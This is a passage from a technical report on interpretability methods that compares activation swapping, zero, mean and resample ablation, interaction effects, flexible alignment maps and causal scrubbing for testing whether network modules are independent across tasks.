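change in the score from a deletion = −β × α(base)

Swapping a part's activation between two inputs measures how much its contribution differs between them, while deleting the part measures the size of that contribution on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small. For example, a part that contributes 10 on both inputs has no effect when swapped and a large effect when deleted.

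In Khemais's numerical case, each part contributes −0.5 on an input whose answer is "no" and 1 on an input whose answer is "yes". The score for the "no" input is −1. Swapping in any one part from the "yes" input raises the score by 1.5, which flips the decision. Deleting a part raises it by only 0.5, so the decision stays the same. The table works through the case with three parts, where the score must include a fixed term of 0.5, and also shows the effects on the "yes" input.

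| Intervention | Score, "no" input | Score, "yes" input |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 3.5 |
| Swap one part from the other input | 0.5 (flips) | 2 |
| Delete one part | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Delete all three parts | 0.5 (flips) | 0.5 |

"Deletion" here means zero ablation, but mean ablation gives the same result. The average contribution over the two inputs is 0.25, so mean-ablating one part moves the output for the "no" input only to −0.25.

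Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, because the other parts still support the right answer after a deletion. This explanation is correct only if one considers both inputs. With a single part and a fixed term of −0.5, a swap still flips the answer on the "no" input and a deletion still does not. But deleting the part flips the answer on the "yes" input, from 0.5 to −0.5. With two or more parts, deleting one flips neither answer, so accuracy doesn't fall.

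The experimental example is less extreme than the theorem. In a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, swapping the output of one MLP block flipped the answer on 85% of pairs. Ablating the weights behind that output left the network correct on 57% of the type of input that had received the swap. The two tests give clearly different estimates of how much the block matters, but the network still failed on 43% of these inputs after the ablation, so the block is not dispensable.

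The theorem implies that modularity scores can miss redundant modules. If three modules in a network can each supply the answer to an addition problem, ablating one may cause no within drop, so the network appears to have no addition module. A cross drop of zero can mislead in the same way. Addition's neurons may hold one of several copies of a signal that verb agreement uses, and verb agreement could still use the other copies after those neurons are ablated. A swap can expose the copy because it inserts a contrary signal instead of removing one. In the table, however, this works in only one direction, because the other two parts outweigh the swapped one on the "yes" input. Researchers who suspect redundancy should therefore swap in both directions and also ablate the suspected copies together.

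### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Khemais's conditions exclude interactions between parts, but trained networks are full of them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that interactions make the effect of a swap depend on its direction. Let x be a clean input, x′ a corrupted one, and Y the measured output. Then

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x with P taken from x′)

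PIE = Y(x′ with P taken from x) − Y(x′)

INT = NIE − PIE

Most swapping experiments measure the natural indirect effect (NIE) of a part of the network. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is that part's effect when the rest of the network is processing the corrupted input. The interaction (INT) is how much the part's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

The switch in Example 2, where the network computes b × c, shows why this matters for independence. Take a clean input with b = 1 and c = 1, and a corrupted one with b = −1 and c = 0. Swapping the corrupted c into the clean run lowers the product from 1 to 0, so NIE is 1. Swapping the clean c into the corrupted run lowers it from 0 to −1, so PIE is −1 and INT is 2. The same unit raises the output in one run and lowers it in the other, so no single number describes its effect on task B. A score that uses only one direction of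 swapping can't show this difference.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_P‖ × ‖δ_R‖ × (maximum curvature)

Here δ_P is the difference in the part's output between the two inputs, and δ_R is the difference in everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from linearity. Interactions can therefore grow as the clean and patched activations move apart, and they vanish if the later layers only add up the effects. When the activations of six attention heads in GPT-2-small were moved step by step towards their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

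Even a network that only adds can show an interaction if the measure is accuracy. In the three-part table, one swap changes the score by 1.5 in either direction, so INT is zero for the score. But the swap flips the answer on only one of the two inputs. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, NIE is 0 and PIE is 1, so INT is −1. Modularity scores based on accuracy can therefore include interactions that come only from the threshold.

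The effects in trained models are large. On indirect object identification in GPT-2-small, head L9H9 had the highest PIE, raising the model's preference for the right name by 2.575 in the corrupted run. Its NIE in the clean run was only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281, so it ranked twelfth by NIE.

Agreement between the two rankings of heads depends on how similar the paired prompts are. In GPT-2-small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For indirect object identification, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2-small and 0.15 in GPT-2-medium. Similar prompts keep interactions small, but they can also hide heads involved in the task. When the corruption only swapped the two names, the NIE ranking left all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. With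 unrelated names, one of those heads ranked second.

Groups of parts also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of three groups of heads with those from the prompt that had unrelated names: the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task, the model's other heads, and all 144 heads together.

| Heads replaced | Fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
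| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups worked independently, replacing both would cause a performance drop of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.5 smaller, less than the drop from replacing the circuit alone. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled, so testing them only in the intact model would be misleading.

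This suggests a direct test of independence between modules P and Q:

interaction(P, Q) = drop(P and Q together) − drop(P) − drop(Q)

A value near zero means that neither module's effect depends on whether the other is disabled. The drops should be measured in the model's preference for the right answer rather than in accuracy, because accuracy at its floor would create a false interaction. Four modules have only six pairs to test, but 144 heads have 10,296, before counting larger groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for every interaction in a modern model is infeasible.

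Interactions also limit how far the dissociation theorem applies. Khemais measured them for 39 ablations in five small transformers and compared the ablated networks' answers with those the additive theory predicted. The predictions tended to become less accurate as the interactions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 ablations failed on the full set, so a large interaction is a reason to doubt the predictions, but there is no known size below which they are reliable.

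### Maps flexible enough to fit any network

All these tests assume the researcher knows where a variable is. When the variable is spread over many neurons, methods such as DAS must learn which coordinates to swap. DAS allows only a rotation or reflection of the original axes, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map from activations to coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each possible answer can be produced by some activation in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify which inputs went into a swap and select an activation that produces the predicted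 answer. The match comes from the map, so the swap reveals nothing about how the network does the task.

Their experiments go further than the proof by including networks that cannot do the task. They trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights and reached an IIA of 100% on indirect object identification. In a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find early on. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A flexible map could therefore find separate coordinates for A and B in a network that has no separate parts for them.

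Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise if the map must be linear, but this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores B in a form that no linear map can isolate, a linear swap could miss it, and a part could wrongly appear not to contain B. Geiger and colleagues therefore leave the choice of map open, citing recurrent networks that appear to need non-linear maps.

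Another reply, which Sutter and colleagues also make, is that the theorem only proves that a perfect map exists. Such a map would be an extreme case of overfitting, and training might not find it, nor might it work on new inputs. This reply weakens the theorem more than the experiments, because the experiments measured IIA on held-out examples. Training sometimes failed, too. IIA stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first shape unchanged, even with non-linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited size.

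A more useful safeguard is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly both before and throughout training, so their scores are weak evidence of what the model learned. Linear maps approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task. The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is therefore better evidence than a high score alone.

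The objection is much weaker when researchers swap a fixed list of neurons, as Han and colleagues did, because the swap involves no trained map that could itself produce the result. Researchers still have some freedom in choosing which neurons to swap, so they should run the test on inputs they did not use to choose them.

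## What causal scrubbing recommends

A researcher who replaces the values of a fixed list of neurons still has to decide which inputs the new values come from. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, derives this choice from the hypothesis being tested. The researcher writes down what each part of the network is supposed to compute, and the algorithm makes every replacement that would not hurt performance if the hypothesis were true. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

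### From a hypothesis to replacement inputs

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as three things:

- G, a graph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are activations and the last node is usually the loss
- I, a smaller graph of the simple features that the network supposedly computes
- c, a correspondence that gives each node of I a partner in G, such that any arrow between two nodes of I also exists between their partners

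By leaving a node of G without a partner, the researcher claims that it is unimportant. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset D and start at the last node.
2. For each activation that feeds this node and has a partner in I, draw a new input on which the partner has the same value as on the reference. Make the new input the reference for that activation and repeat the procedure from there.
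3. Take all the activations that feed this node but have no partner from one random input.
4. Compute the node from this mixture of values.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

In one causal scrubbing example, each input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of those two numbers is, and C doesn't matter. A run on the reference input (5, 6, 7) could go as follows, with invented draws.

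| Node | What the new input must share | With which input | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3 | (5, 6, 7) | (1, 9, 2) |
| A | The first number is not above 3 | (1, 9, 2) | (2, 8, 5) |
| B | The second number is above 3 | (1, 9, 2) | (0, 4, 1) |
| C | Nothing | None | (7, 2, 6) |

A now represents "no", although the first number of the reference input is 5. Under the hypothesis, this doesn't change the loss, which depends only on D, and D still represents "yes". Causal scrubbing also makes replacements inside A, which receives the first number 2 together with a second and third number from a random input.

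*Causal scrubbing* proves in its appendix that this procedure mixes inputs as randomly as the hypothesis allows. Each node of I still receives its usual combinations of feature values, and everything else varies freely.

The result is the scrubbed loss, which the Redwood researchers convert to a fraction:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the undisturbed network, and L_shuffled is its loss when the labels are randomly permuted. The fraction is 1 if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged, and it can exceed 1 or be negative.

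*Causal scrubbing* applies the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A hypothesis about which three attention heads matter, and what each one checks, recovered 93% of the loss. Adding claims about how those heads compute their results reduced this to 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, and the last one combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

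The 72% figure is hard to interpret. The intact network's loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, so the scrubbed loss was about 1.2. A model that ignored its input and always predicted the true proportion of balanced strings would have a lower loss, 0.57. Shuffled labels are a lenient baseline for a confident network, because its confident mistakes make L_shuffled very large. In a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, a co-author says his biggest regret is that he thought he knew how to interpret these numbers.

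### The claim that module P does not matter for task B

This claim needs only three nodes in G: P, R (everything that reaches the later layers by other routes), and the later layers together with the loss. Only R and the last node have partners in I. If R's partner has a different value on every input, the algorithm must leave R's activations unchanged. P takes its activations from a random input, so the test reduces to resample ablation of P.

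According to Chan and colleagues, this test allows task B to depend on the distribution of P's activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. In Example 1, the claim that h does not matter for task B therefore passes, although it failed under zero ablation.

The algorithm takes both test inputs and replacements from D, which is a problem for modularity studies because the measured effect of an ablation can depend on the choice of D. In Example 2, resampling the switch c does not reduce performance on task B if D contains only task B's own inputs, but reduces it by 25 points if D is the whole dataset. The formal definition allows this wider test, because the researcher can count the loss on task B's inputs and score all other inputs as zero. The narrow test shows that performance on task B does not depend on variation in c among the task's own inputs, while the wide test shows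 that it does depend on c staying on.

### The objections to zero and mean ablation

The Redwood researchers want to know whether the current network uses the information in a module. They argue that zero and mean ablation test whether a slightly different network uses it, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes three ways this can go wrong.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can both take the network off-distribution in an unprincipled way. The appendix illustrates this with a module that has two-dimensional activations. Zero may be far from any activation that occurs, and the mean may not be plausible either. If the activations form a ring, their mean is in the empty centre. The ablated network could then perform better or worse than it should, so a cross drop could be too large or too small. Training with dropout makes zero a little more reasonable, but researchers rarely know how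 a network handles dropout internally.

Resampling has a weaker form of the same problem, since P's new value may never occur alongside the rest of the network's current activations. But here the hypothesis implies that the combination is harmless. In the earlier network with units U and V, replacing U made task C fail because a later unit reacted when U exceeded V. A causal scrubbing test would reject the claim that U does not matter for task C, which is correct in the sense that the task relies on U never exceeding V. But the task uses no information from U, and few researchers would want to include U in task C's module. A resampling result can therefore count against independence for reasons that have little to do with modularity.

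The second objection is that a constant can bias the output. In the earlier example of a network that estimates a number, suppose that setting an unimportant module to its mean raises every estimate by 2. The error then grows from 3 to 5 on a test set where the network normally guesses 3 too high, and shrinks from 3 to 1 on a test set where it normally guesses 3 too low. The module's measured effect is +2 on the first set, −2 on the second and 0 on an equal mixture of the two. A cross drop would therefore depend on the composition of the test set even though the module is unimportant. Random patches avoid this if the module's natural values make no difference to the estimate.

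Finally, zero and mean ablation remove variation that the network may depend on. In the earlier network with a backup module, removing it would make the within drop or the cross drop too small.

Removing a unit's variation can also make the ablated network more accurate than the original. Suppose a network answers sign(b + n) on task B, where b is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and the unit n is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, regardless of b. The network is right 75% of the time. Zero and mean ablation both set n to 0 and raise accuracy to 100%, a drop of −25 points. Resampling leaves accuracy at 75%, so the drop is zero. Researchers who averaged the −25 with a drop of 25 points on another task would get a cross drop of zero and miss that task's real dependence on the unit.

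These examples are hypothetical, but baselines also disagree in practice. *Zero and mean ablation disagree*, an informal report on a single attention head, found that zeroing the head reduced the activity of one sparse-autoencoder feature by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. The author had half-drafted an account of a one-head circuit before checking the second method. Without a resample ablation, we can't tell which result better describes how the intact network works.

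### One replacement input or several

When a hypothesis treats several activations as unimportant, the algorithm by default uses one random input for those that feed the same node and separate inputs for those that feed different nodes. In the appendix's example, activations R and S feed node V, while X and Y feed node Z, so R and S share one random input and X and Y share another. The algorithm could instead take all the unimportant activations from one random input or draw an input for each.

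Chan and colleagues explain in a footnote that, without sharing a random input across activations, the result would depend on how the researcher draws the graph. The researcher could treat an attention layer as a single activation or as one activation per head. The network is the same either way, but sampling separately for every activation would give one random input in the first case and many in the second.

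The appendix adds that the later layers should receive somewhat reasonable inputs that keep some of their usual correlations, though nobody knows exactly which correlations matter. It treats all three options (sampling one input overall, one per node, or one per activation) as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. More independent draws make the hypothesis more specific, because they permit more replacements.

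The choice can decide whether a module looks independent. Suppose units h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, which is +1 or −1 at random and unrelated to b. On task B, the network answers b if the units match and −b if they don't. It could compute this as sign(b × h₁ × h₂) or sign(b × (1 − |h₁ − h₂|)), which are equal whenever each unit is +1 or −1. The next table shows the drop in accuracy for each version, in percentage points.

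| Replacement | Drop, product version | Drop, difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean (both are 0) | 50 | 0 |
| Both units from one random input | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit from its own random input | 50 | 50 |
| h₁ from a random input, h₂ unchanged | 50 | 50 |

Zero and mean ablation each give different results for two networks that behave identically on every input, because both methods set units to 0, where the networks' formulas disagree. Resampling treats the two networks alike, but its result depends entirely on whether the units' replacement values come from the same input. If they do, the values always match and task B is unaffected, whereas values drawn from separate inputs match only half the time.

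Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Task B does not use the sign that the pair carries, but it needs the two units to agree. If both units belong to module P, the claim "P does not matter for task B" is about the whole module, so the units should be resampled from the same input. If h₁ belongs to P and h₂ to another module Q, resampling P alone breaks the match. Task B then depends on P, and the 50-point drop is correct.

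If the hypothesis divides the later layers into several nodes, module P can feed more than one of them, and the default rule can give each node P's activations from a different input. A researcher who wants to test P as a whole should either keep the later layers as one node or specify that all copies of P share an input.

Separate draws can make the test more lenient. Suppose two units each add the same random error e, with variance σ², to the network's output. Their total error is 2e, which has variance 4σ². With separate draws, the errors are independent and their sum has a variance of only 2σ². The scrubbed network is then less noisy than the real one and may perform better. According to the appendix, this gain can hide a loss elsewhere.

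### A procedure for modularity claims

The method suggests the following procedure for testing whether addition's neurons are independent of verb agreement. The numbers are invented.

1. State the invariance. For example: "The loss on verb agreement does not rise when addition's neurons take their activations from another input, with all of them taken from the same input."
2. Name the reference distribution. Use agreement sentences to test for differences within the task, and a mixture of agreement sentences, addition problems and other text to test whether the task needs a value that is constant across its own inputs. Report the two results separately.
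3. Resample many times for each test input and keep the individual results as well as the average.
4. Report the intact, scrubbed and shuffled losses, along with the loss from always guessing the base rate.
5. Run the same test on subtraction, where the invariance should fail if the neurons form an arithmetic module.

| Tested task | Source of replacements | Intact loss | Scrubbed loss | Shuffled loss | Loss recovered |
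|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreement sentences | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 99% |
| Agreement | Mixed text | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 75% |
| Subtraction | Subtraction problems | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.20 | 20% |

In this case, verb agreement hardly depends on how the values of addition's neurons vary across agreement sentences. It does depend on those neurons staying close to the values they have on such sentences, or at least values from other text disrupt it. Measuring a single cross drop would have revealed only one of these findings.

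Loss is a better measure than accuracy here because it also reflects a weakened preference for the right answer. But the Redwood researchers caution that the recovered percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses, so dividing the 20% by the 99% would not give a valid modularity score. Researchers should also publish the raw losses, because a very high shuffled loss can make a damaging ablation look mild.

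### Where the test can mislead

Causal scrubbing is better at testing whether something is unimportant than whether it is important. If a hypothesis gives every activation a counterpart that distinguishes all inputs, no activation can be replaced, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Adding P to a hypothesis can therefore never show that P matters. To show that, a hypothesis that leaves P out has to fail, which is why the procedure includes subtraction.

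A commenter on *Causal scrubbing* suggested making replacements that should change the behaviour and checking that they do. The reply was that such replacements might take the network off-distribution in ways that matter, so a correct hypothesis could fail the check. Interchange interventions within a task's ordinary inputs reduce this risk and also test what P contributes.

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish hypotheses that group the dataset's inputs in the same way. If every plural subject in the dataset appears in a long sentence and every singular one in a short sentence, a researcher could mislabel a length detector as a number detector and recover just as much loss. This could make two tasks seem to share a feature that only one of them uses. Adding short sentences with plural subjects and long ones with singular subjects helps. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one node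 giving the right answer can also pass without revealing anything about the modules inside it.

Researchers also can't always find suitable replacements, since the partner must have exactly the same value on both inputs. The Redwood researchers give the example of a text with one first name at three particular positions and one last name at three others, which may be unique in a web-scale dataset. This problem doesn't arise for the simple claim that P does not matter, because P can take its activation from any input.

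#### Errors that cancel

Average accuracy can stay the same even when an ablation changes many individual answers. Suppose a network guesses on task B by copying a random sign from P, so it is right half the time. After resampling, it copies another random sign and is still right half the time. Accuracy does not drop, even though P determines every answer. Comparing each answer before and after the ablation would show that half of them changed.

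In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a false hypothesis makes a network look far better than it is. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which is effectively random. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both modes. The network cannot compute hashes, so it guesses in easy mode, averaging 0.5 points, and outputs "I don't know" in hard mode, scoring 0.

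The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in easy mode but the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard input with any input that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the network guesses the hard input's correct answer. The average score rises from 0 to 5 in hard mode and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in easy mode, so the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. Such a large rise would be suspicious by itself, but in a larger hypothesis a similar gain could offset the drop in score caused by another false claim.

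One commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original outputs instead of comparing losses. In the commenter's example, a network has learned sin(x), but the researcher tests it on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that computes cos(x) has the same expected squared error, so comparing losses would not detect the change.

The reply was that a better metric would fix this example, but that matching outputs also has problems. It requires the hypothesis to explain random noise, and it can miss parts that cancel. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit with only the first term gives exactly the right output but misses the other two parts of the mechanism. For a claim that P does not matter for task B, it seems best to report both the change in outputs and the change in loss. If the outputs change but the loss does not, P affects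 the task without helping or harming it on average.

#### Replacements that random draws miss

If one replacement in every hundred makes the network fail on task B, the average drop is only 1 point, but that one replacement is a counterexample to complete independence. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's under resample ablation. Of the three published circuits they tested, those for indirect object identification and for completing Python documentation failed to match the model even on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

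The Redwood researchers propose letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. Their operation join(h₁, h₂) allows only the replacements that both hypotheses allow. If the added details change the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the hash example, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Easy inputs could then replace only easy inputs, and hard inputs only hard ones, which would return the average score to 0.25 and show that the gain was false.

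Joining can only remove permitted replacements, so the adversary is in effect looking for the subset of them that makes the hypothesis look worst. A harsher test would look for the single worst replacement for each input. For a modularity claim, this would mean choosing the values of P that most damage task B instead of drawing them at random. Such a search could also exploit noise.

A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a compromise in which an adversary chooses which parts to ablate but must use one scheme for a whole batch of inputs, so it cannot tailor the ablation to the noise in each input. The same restriction would suit a search over replacement values.

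That post also shows why a search for removable parts needs an independent check. Its author looked for small circuits by zeroing the rest of a model. He or she trained the search on a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, while similar performance on the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Zeroing the right combination of nodes had produced an ability that there was no reason to expect in the original model. The author considers causal scrubbing a step in the right direction but possibly too strict.

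The adversarial approach has unsolved problems. The researcher and the adversary may draw the network's graph in incompatible ways, and no general method exists for combining their hypotheses. The Redwood researchers also suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation. Other tests don't solve this either, since *A comparison of causal scrubbing* finds that causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and a third method each accept some hypotheses that another rejects.

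Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later concluded that fully faithful explanations of realistic models are probably infeasible. In his review of *Causal scrubbing*, he recommends judging work on model internals by how useful it is in practical tasks instead. He is mainly pessimistic about complete explanations, which require many replacements at once. Testing whether one module matters for one task is much less ambitious and takes only one altered run per draw.

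### The dispute over a single correct ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation, because the ablation helps define the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification must include the components that make the model output a name. Under mean ablation over similar prompts, the circuit can omit those components and only needs the ones that select the right name.

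A commenter objected that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough, such as zero ablation for finding out what would reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The reply was that this was the point of the post. Both therefore agree that the question determines the ablation, and differ mainly in whether they describe this as one correct method or many possible tasks.

In another comment, a reader pointed out that the post's advice overlooked using a mean over general web text, which would also remove the signal to output a name and so should work as well as zero for that purpose. Miller and colleagues accepted the correction.

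The more substantial disagreement is about whether mean ablation has any use of its own. Let f(x, y) be the output when the part under study keeps its value x and everything else takes the value y from another input. According to the commenter, researchers want the average of f(x, y) over all y. Mean ablation computes f(x, average y), which is the same only if f is linear in y, so the commenter sees it as an approximation that saves compute. The reply was that resampling takes no more compute, and that it biases the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas a mean does not.

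Miller and colleagues' own results illustrate that bias. They retested a published circuit that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit could tell the sports apart when its discoverers mean-ablated the connections outside it, but its accuracy fell to zero under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues explain that when a model has lost the relevant information, mean ablation makes its answers random, which gives 33% accuracy, whereas resample ablation pushes it towards a particular wrong sport, which gives 0%. But if the replacements were random and the sports equally common, about a third of the replacements should have favoured the right sport by chance. The 0% score suggests that they came from athletes in other sports, which this report would call counterfactual ablation. With random replacements, the bias would probably average out in the accuracy score,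 though confident wrong answers would still raise the loss.

Mean and resample ablation are also two ends of a range. If a unit's activation is replaced with its average over n random inputs, the average squared change is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the unit's variance. This is 2σ² for resample ablation, which uses one input, and approaches σ² for mean ablation as the sample grows. Miller and colleagues found that the score of the indirect object circuit rose with the number of prompts in the mean, and that they needed only about four to reproduce the published figure of 87%. They suspect that small samples bias the model towards particular wrong names. Reports of mean ablation should therefore state the sample size as well as the reference distribution.

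The best evidence that the ablation must match the question comes from tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program. An earlier study defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but searched for them with resample ablation, and its three search algorithms performed fairly poorly. Miller and colleagues report that all three recovered the correct circuits perfectly once both steps used resample ablation and all the algorithms worked on connections instead of whole components. The networks had not changed, so the poor scores came from the mismatch between the definition and the search. Modularity studies face the same risk when they select neurons under one baseline and test them under another.
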